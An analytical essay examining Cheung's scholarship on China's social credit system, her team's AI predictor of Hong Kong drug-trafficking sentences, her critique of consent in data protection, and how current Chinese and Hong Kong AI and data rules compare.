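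The sixth step depends on a distinction between the "data self", the identity that a system builds from data about someone, and the "bio-self", the natural person. The data self dominates when it determines which opportunities the person gets, so that he begins to live for its sake. This has already partly happened to the defaulter, since his listing is enough to stop a ticket sale without the seller knowing why he failed to pay.

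People can game such a system by concentrating on the few acts that improve their records most. The study app had over 210,000 users by May 2020, and Chen and Cheung think it surged in popularity probably because people were eager to improve their credit profiles. They add that nobody can establish with certainty a causal link between frequent use of the app and a user's actual creditworthiness. Authorities can respond to gaming by changing which acts count, and Chen and Cheung conclude that the harder people try to win, the more tightly the system binds them. A less gloomy reading is also possible, because someone who answers ideology quizzes for a cheaper loan may not believe any of the ideology. In that case, the bio-self is using the data self, and the state has learned little about the person.

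Listed people could seek credit repair by asking authorities to remove their names and lift the restrictions. A 2019 national policy let them support the request with volunteer work and charity, as well as by correcting the original conduct. Chen and Cheung object that this favours people with money and connections, and they doubt that an unrelated good deed restores trust.

The article ends with a warning to democracies. Its authors borrow the phrase "digital panopticon" from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who argues that people now expose themselves willingly, for pleasure or convenience. Companies collect what people reveal, and governments can then obtain it, as Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and British intelligence showed. The pandemic accustomed people to more of this. But the authors concede that American surveillance had a narrower purpose, finding terrorists, and that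 people in the West usually have several data identities instead of one. By their own account, the danger in China comes from a state that sets the standards of behaviour, judges compliance, imposes the punishment and faces no constitutional review. Large stores of company data do not create such a state, so the warning is weak as a forecast, though it is a good reason to restrict government access to those stores.

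### Cheung and the Orwellian picture

In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". *The Economist* had already run the headline "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State". *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, criticises this and other press reactions as hyperbole.

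Cheung's early comments, like the opening pages of the 2017 article, were closer to this picture than her later work. In an interview with the HKU Bulletin (2018) that January, she likened China to "a big data laboratory" and said that there was "arguably" 360-degree surveillance, but she attributed the word "Orwellian" to others and called the question "unresolved". The magazine itself went further, describing a system that would rate people on their political leanings and purchases. It also presented about five million blocked attempts to buy air tickets as consequences of "a low score", but the people blocked were on the courts' list of defaulters, which does not depend on a score.

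The 2021 article corrects much of this. Chen and Cheung count credit-scoring programmes in at least 21 cities as of May 2019 and stress how much they differ. Most offer modest benefits for high scores, such as faster paperwork, and seldom specify punishments for low ones, perhaps because residents of Suining county had resisted a harsher scheme in 2010. In Rongcheng, the best-known example, everyone starts with 1,000 points and falls into one of six grades from AAA to D. Chen and Cheung also state that only the financial function uses big data analytics, and only to a limited extent.

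Despite these corrections, they still call the system inescapable and borrow the phrase "digital iron cage of subordination". This language fits poorly with a thesis about what might happen later. As Chen and colleagues in Munich point out, most Chinese citizens are not on any list.

### Administrative records or one system?

Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center has made the fullest case against the alarm over social credit. *Untrustworthy* divides social credit into financial reporting, administrative enforcement and moral education. These are almost exactly Chen and Cheung's three functions, but Daum insists on treating them separately because their goals, methods and even terminology differ. He argues that the system mostly consolidates existing government records, such as penalties and licences, and that no high-level document mentions a social credit score. Local programmes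 deduct points for breaking the law, but the consequences are trivial beside the ordinary legal penalty, such as criminal punishment for drunk driving. His later article, *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations* (2021), describes social credit as a "bureaucratic interface" for existing legal and regulatory systems.

Others reach similar conclusions. Horsley calls the system a "patchwork" and writes that people who have never run a business, borrowed money, broken the law or defaulted on a judgment are unlikely to be in its database. Yu and Creemers write in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* that local governments tried to extend the system into everyday life but failed, often after public protest. Brussee adds in *China’s social credit system is actually quite boring* that it mostly targets businesses.

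Chen and Cheung had anticipated this point. They accept that implementation is fragmented and inconsistent but deny that the SCS is "simply a patchwork of uncoordinated building blocks". They argue that state authorities steer all of it and that its parts share standards, a central platform and a common method of rewarding and punishing.

That reply works for blacklists, because a defaulter has to deal with the court, his bank and the railway all at once, even though they may keep separate records. Daum describes travel bans as essentially unique to the courts' list, but the 2018 notice on trains extends them to smokers and others who have not defied a judgment. The reply is much weaker for scores, which differ from city to city and rarely affect anyone's life. The infrastructure was also less uniform than the article suggests. Chen and colleagues in Munich report that the 30 blacklist and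 redlist platforms examined each had a different database design.

The two sides also disagree less about punishment than about surveillance. Horsley criticises unclear listing standards, missing notice and restrictions that continue after a debt is paid. In *Rule of Trust*, Chen, Lin and Liu reject the stories about artificial intelligence and a universal score but still find the joint sanctions arbitrary and disproportionate. Daum asks whether the real problem is enforcement or the unjust laws that the system enforces, such as limits on speech. Chen and Cheung's best examples are a good answer to this, because an extra punishment can be excessive even when the law behind it is fair. On democracies, Daum is more convincing than they are. He warns that if China serves as an imaginary extreme, anything milder at home starts to look acceptable.

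### What has happened since 2020

In December 2020, the State Council responded to complaints about excess by telling authorities to act lawfully, protect people's rights, be prudent and manage the system through lists. Chen and Cheung noted the guidance's call for proportionality but expected little from it. The guidance was still in circulation in September 2025, when 重庆市渝中区发展和改革委员会 (2025), a district planning office in Chongqing, sent it to local departments again.

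National catalogues turned part of this guidance into firmer limits. According to 国家发展改革委、中国人民银行's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）》的说明*, the regulators' notes to the 2025 edition, agencies may enter only 13 categories of information in credit records. The newest edition of a companion list sets out 14 punitive measures, as GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reported in April 2026. Officials can therefore no longer simply invent a new kind of bad record. But the catalogue makes an exception for central party and government policy documents as well as for laws, so the leadership can widen it without going through the legislature. Honours for honesty also remain among the 13 categories, which keeps official values within the system.

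The vague concept of credit has survived too. Kuo (2024) points out in *Social Credit System in China* that a draft national law of November 2022 still had no clear definition of social credit. The draft treated as dishonest any conduct that state organs lawfully recognise as dishonest. A national action plan, gov.cn's *2024—2025 年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, still listed speeding up the law's passage as a task. Meanwhile, local legislation spread from nine provincial-level regions at the end of 2020 to 20 by Kuo's count. Chaoyang, in Liaoning province, received approval for a regulation in July 2026. 朝阳市人民代表大会常务委员会's *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026) still defines social credit as performing one's legal or agreed duties, the same merger of law-abidingness and trustworthiness that Chen and Cheung had criticised.

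Their prediction depends on integration, which has advanced unevenly. The action plan called for a network covering every kind of subject, every category of credit information and every region. In March 2025, the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council (中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅, 2025) asked for public and market credit information to be combined and for social credit to become part of all areas of economic and social development. They also required rewards and punishments to be lawful and reasonable, and told authorities to keep records of government departments that break their own commitments. The government office of Xiamen (厦门市人民政府办公厅, 2025) plans to collect complete social insurance, utility, tax and property data for the city's credit system.

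So far, functions have merged most clearly in the assessment of companies. A State Council plan from spring 2026 combines public credit evaluation with commercial ratings in one assessment of each enterprise, according to Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026). Chen and Cheung expressly excluded the assessment of businesses from their article. A similar assessment of individuals would strongly support their prediction, and the enterprise scheme provides a model for one. For now, the data-sharing half of their condition is well on its way to being met, but there is only limited, local evidence of a single judgment of each citizen connected to police and neighbourhood surveillance.

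Credit repair has improved most. New NDRC measures took effect on 1 April 2026, and 舞钢市社会信用体系建设领导小组办公室's *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026), a notice from a city credit office in Henan, reproduces them. The measures give listed people a right to repair unless a law, regulation or central policy excludes it. Repair is defined as requiring them to correct the misconduct and perform the related duties. The definition does not mention charity, which answers one of Chen and Cheung's objections. Once a record is repaired, authorities must stop publishing, sharing and using it and lift the punishments at the same time, which should help people who have paid their debts but still face restrictions.

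The central bank has kept its own route. Under a one-time policy, 中国人民银行 (2025) stopped displaying personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan that were overdue between 2020 and 2025 if the borrower repaid them in full by the end of March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. But both routes require people to meet their obligations first, so neither helps a borrower who is still too poor to pay.

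## Algorithmic decisions, the limits of consent and the design of regulation

While criticising semi-automated punishment on the mainland, Cheung was helping to build a system that predicts the prison sentences Hong Kong judges will give drug traffickers. The team included the computer scientist Ben Kao and Yongxi Chen, her co-author on social credit. Wu, Kao and colleagues (2020) presented the research at JURIX, a conference on law and computing, in *Integrating Domain Knowledge in AI-Assisted Criminal Sentencing of Drug Trafficking Cases*. The university launched a public version of the system in May 2021.

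### Predicting a prison sentence

Hong Kong's Court of Appeal issues guidelines that give a range of prison terms for each quantity of a drug. A judge chooses a starting point, usually within that range, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating factors, and reduces it if the defendant has pleaded guilty.

A case from 2020 shows how the calculation works. A Tanzanian woman pleaded guilty to bringing 48.3 grams of cocaine into Hong Kong, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *HKSAR v Herry Jane Yusuph* (2020), an official summary of her appeal. The range for 10 to 50 grams is five to eight years, or 60 to 96 months, as CLIC's *What constitutes "dangerous drugs"?*, a page on a public legal information site, sets out. If the term rises evenly with weight across that range, 48.3 grams gives:

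60 + 36 × (48.3 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) ≈ 94.5 months

The judge chose 96 months, about six weeks more. Taking off a third for the guilty plea would leave 64 months, but she received 68. The summary does not explain the difference. Adding six months for importing the drug before taking off the third would give exactly 68.

Users of the predictor enter similar facts: the types and weights of the drugs, the plea, and any aggravating or mitigating factors. HKU (2021) explained at the launch that the system covers eight drugs and that legal experts supplied the guidelines, the order of the steps and the factors that judges consider. Computer scientists then used neural networks to estimate how many months each factor adds or removes, drawing on about 3,000 judgments published between 1998 and 2019, according to HKU Bulletin's *Using AI to Predict Trafficking Sentences* (2021). In the cocaine case,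 the legal framework would supply the range of five to eight years, and past judgments an estimate of the increase for importing. The model therefore does not have to work out the guidelines from a few thousand cases.

The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong drug offenders get clearer view of options* reports that the team said it could predict sentences with "up to 90 per cent accuracy". That could mean that nine predictions in ten fell within some margin of the actual term, or that the average error was a tenth of the term, which is almost seven months on a 68-month sentence. The university's announcement and magazine article give no error measure and no comparison with a simpler method.

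The natural baseline for the neural networks is straight-line arithmetic. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong has built an app that calculates this "arithmetic starting point", according to its Faculty of Law. In the cocaine case, arithmetic alone came within about six weeks of the judge's starting point. A high accuracy figure would therefore not prove that the neural networks added much, although they could add more in cases with several drugs or unusual circumstances.

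### What the predictor was for

Wu and colleagues proposed four uses for their models. One was to detect changes in legal rules. If a model fits older judgments but its predictions for newer ones are consistently too high or consistently too low, judges have probably changed their practice. Another was to identify which facts affect sentences most, so that lawyers can compare those facts with the reasons judges give.

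The other two uses concern explainability and fairness. The public tool shows how much each factor changes the predicted term and links to relevant judgments. This explains how the model calculated the term, but a judge may have reached the same term by different reasoning. Fairness is harder, because a model that copies the courts accurately will also copy their biases. CLIC lists being an asylum seeker among the factors that may lengthen a sentence. A predictor that ignored this factor might look fairer, but it would give asylum seekers a less accurate idea of what to expect.

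Cheung said the software was for lawyers, social workers and teachers who sometimes struggle to explain the legal principles. The team worked with the Hong Kong Federation of Youth Groups, whose social workers counsel young people at risk of drug crime and help offenders plan for prison. The social workers had mostly relied on their own cases, old judgments and newspaper reports. By November 2021 people were using the predictor about 50 times a day, and the team was working on a similar tool for personal injury compensation.

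The law has since moved away from the judgments behind the model. In the cocaine case, decided two weeks before the 2020 conference, the Court of Appeal rejected a "discretionless" starting point based on quantity. It held that judges must always consider the offender's role and distinguished five common roles, from courier to international operator. Ho and Wan (2024), in *The Anatomy of the Six-Step Sentencing Approach for Drug Trafficking*, describe this case and two later ones as a move from arithmetic towards structured discretion. None of the predictor's four questions deals separately with role, though the aggravating factors might cover part of it.

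Kwong (2025), in *Drug sentencing guidelines revised*, reports that the court also changed its guidelines for heroin, cocaine and ice (methamphetamine) in March 2025. The court cut one woman's sentence for trafficking 4,470 grams of cocaine from 27 years and 10 months to 25 years. In a later appeal involving several drugs, the judges dropped two of the three tests used to check such sentences, according to Plowman Chambers. A model that relied on judgments from 1998 to 2019 would reproduce rules that no longer apply, especially for large quantities.

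The predictor predates general-purpose chatbots, and some of its makers have moved on to newer methods. In 2024, Wu published a paper with Kao and Chen, but not Cheung, on using language models to write legal analysis. Other researchers still combine explicit sentencing rules with neural networks, as in *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025).

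### Advice and automatic punishment

Comparing Cheung's predictor with the mainland's blacklists, which she does not do herself, is useful for deciding what to regulate. The predictor is more sophisticated, but the number it produces triggers nothing automatically, and a judge need never see it. A blacklist needs only database matching, but a match blocks a ticket sale. A law that imposed its strictest duties on the most advanced technology would focus on the predictor and might not cover the blacklist at all.

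Advice can also do harm. In the cocaine case, the guilty plea reduced the sentence by almost three years. A prediction that overstated the sentence after a trial could frighten an innocent defendant into pleading guilty. A lawyer can spot such an error more easily than a defendant using the website alone, so it matters that Cheung's team did not intend the tool to replace legal advice. The tool's advice would also become more like a decision if judges had to justify every departure from its predictions.

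### Why Cheung distrusts consent

Consent would solve little in either case, since people seldom agree to their own punishment. Cheung also doubts that consent protects people when they do give it.

She developed this criticism in her work on medical research, where consent has long been a basic safeguard. Her 2018 article "Moving Beyond Consent for Citizen Science in Big Data Health and Medical Research" concerned projects in which members of the public contribute to research. Someone who shares health records for one study can hardly foresee every later study that might use them. In her January 2018 interview about social credit, Cheung also called for a "risk-based or harm-based regime".

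A risk-based regime requires an organisation to take precautions before it uses a system, with stricter duties where the risks are greater. A harm-based regime focuses on the injury and who must repair it. Both apply whether or not the person affected has consented. For a blacklist, a risk-based regime might require officials to test how often their records match the wrong person, while a harm-based one would compensate a passenger who missed a journey because of such an error.

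Cheung set out the problem most fully in "From Data Subjects to Data Sovereigns", her chapter in Chander and Sun (2023), *Data Sovereignty*. A data subject is the person whom personal data concern, with rights such as access and correction. But data protection laws generally cover data only if they can be linked to an identifiable person, and Cheung argues that this limit no longer works. One study she cites examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with names and account numbers removed. The places and times of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. In another study, four points of place and time identified 95% of people in a mobile phone database of 1.5 million.

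Linking a singled-out record to a name still requires outside information, such as a colleague's knowledge of where the person had lunch on four days. Many people and companies have such information, so removing names offers much less protection than it seems to.

The pandemic gave Cheung several examples:

- In South Korea, authorities published the routes of infected people without their names but with details such as age, sex and nationality. Internet users combined these with other information, identified people and harassed them, much as in the human flesh searches she had studied earlier.
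- Singapore's TraceTogether app exchanged encrypted Bluetooth signals between phones. A central government server linked each user's random ID to a phone number and identity details. The government had promised to use the data only to trace the virus, but later admitted that police could obtain them for criminal investigations.
- In Israel, an AI system used millions of health records, some going back 27 years, to predict who was most at risk. Cheung asks whether healthy people forced into quarantine by such a prediction could challenge it in court.

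Consent could not have prevented all of this. Even the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, often treated as the strictest model, allows authorities controlling an epidemic to process health data without consent. Cheung argues that in ordinary life, consent gives people only an illusion of control. The average user has more than 150 online accounts, and in a survey of 2,000 American consumers, 91% accepted terms of service without reading them. Shorter terms might attract more readers but could leave out important details.

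These examples support different conclusions. Unread terms show that people cannot manage so many agreements. The Singapore case shows that a government can change what data is used for after people have joined. A binding limit on use would address this better than a clearer consent form. The emergency exceptions may not be a defect, because contact tracing would work badly if every infected person could refuse it.

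### What a data sovereign could do

Cheung's alternative is "data self-sovereignty", meaning that individuals should have effective control over data about them, much as a state has authority over its territory. They would have some control over inferences and over data that the law does not currently treat as personal. They could also act through a group or an expert representative instead of dealing with every company alone. Cheung wants this to complement data protection law.

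Cheung's chapter suggests five ways to achieve this:

| Proposal | What it would let a person do |
|---|---|
| Dynamic consent | Change her choices online as researchers propose new uses |
| Collective data rights | Sue with others when each person's loss is small |
| Independent watchdogs | Rely on a regulator with the power and resources to investigate |
| Information fiduciaries | Hold technology companies to duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, like those of a lawyer |
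| Data intermediaries | Have a cooperative negotiate terms before she consents |

Dynamic consent suits a patient in one or two medical studies, but it would multiply the requests that people already fail to read if it were applied to 150 online accounts. Cheung sees much potential to extend it beyond medicine but does not explain how people would cope with these requests. Intermediaries are a better solution to that problem, if they work for their members and do not earn more when more data change hands. Fiduciary duties also reduce the burden on users, though Cheung admits that a user may never find out that a company has broken them.

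The comparison with territory has a deeper problem, because states have borders but one record often concerns several people. If two people meet, either person's phone can reveal the meeting, and Cheung herself notes that analysts can draw accurate inferences about people who never joined a social network. Giving each person control over her own data does not settle what happens when one agrees to share a record of the meeting and the other refuses. Collective rights are more promising, but members of a group can disagree too.

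The word "sovereign" also overstates the control that the proposals would give people over their data. A person who could veto any use of her data could block contact tracing or hide a court judgment. Without a veto, she is still a data subject, but one with better representation, which is worth having. Cheung's other safeguards for the pandemic, such as tests of necessity and proportionality, audits and independent supervision, do not require a veto.

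When applied to a state, the proposals depend heavily on institutions that can resist it. South Korea is the best evidence that such institutions can work. Its human rights commission condemned the publication of patients' details, and the disease control agency then told local governments to publish fewer details and delete them after two weeks. The Dutch data protection authority advised against a bill that would have made telecom companies share data. Cheung acknowledges that such watchdogs need resources and independent power.

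Mainland China has no comparable watchdog that can overrule the party or the central government. A fiduciary duty would bind a technology company but not the agency that orders it to hand over data, and an intermediary cannot negotiate with a court that publishes a blacklist. Self-sovereignty is therefore weakest against the "data state" that Cheung and Chen warned about. A blacklisted borrower would benefit more from notice, reasons, a proportionate penalty and an independent review than from control over his data.

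### How current rules compare

Cheung has no known article since 2022 on the design of AI regulation. Her 2023 chapter comes closest, discussing AI as part of a wider argument about data. Readers can still use her criticisms to test current rules, but the conclusions would not be her own.

| Rules | Role of consent | Role of risk | Role of state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPL on automated decisions | Individuals can refuse some fully automated decisions | Organisations must assess the impact beforehand | State bodies enforce the law, even against other state bodies |
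| Mainland rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI | Users can switch off personalised recommendations; training on personal data needs consent or another legal basis | Services able to influence public opinion need security assessments | Companies file algorithms with the internet regulator and must follow official values |
| Hong Kong data protection law and AI guidance | New uses of personal data generally need consent | Voluntary guidance recommends more human oversight for riskier systems | No general licensing of AI systems |

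Article 24 of the PIPL comes closest to Cheung's concerns. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. These rights do not depend on earlier consent, so people keep them even if they accepted the terms of service without reading them.

The PIPL's rules on automated decision-making may not help the blacklisted borrower, however. The statute defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or assess matters such as someone's behaviour, finances or credit, and then to decide. A booking system that only matches an identity number against a list may not be assessing anything. The railway could also argue that a judge made the real decision by putting the borrower on the list. Yet nobody considers the borrower's circumstances when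 the system refuses the ticket, which was Chen and Cheung's objection. The PIPL also excludes anonymised information, but only if nobody can identify the person or restore the data. On a strict reading, the law would still cover much supposedly anonymous location data.

The mainland's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. Both refer to risk, but much of that risk concerns public opinion and social order. A recommendation system that could spread a protest attracts closer scrutiny than a small blacklist that wrongly stops people from travelling. Cheung's phrase "risk-based or harm-based" does not specify whose risk counts, so a government can formally satisfy it while protecting itself. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but regulators have so far relied mainly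 on separate rules for particular technologies. A general law would address her concerns better if it covered state agencies and let affected people challenge their decisions.

Hong Kong relies on existing law and on guidance such as the Privacy Commissioner's 2024 model framework for organisations that use AI. The framework recommends assessing risks and giving people a larger role in high-risk decisions, but an organisation that ignores it breaks the law only if it also breaches the PDPO or another statute. The ordinance gives people no general right to refuse an automated decision. It also barely covers mistakes by Cheung's own predictor, since users can enter a drug weight and a plea without naming anyone. It would not require the developers to publish the model's error rate or warn users that the sentencing guidelines have changed.
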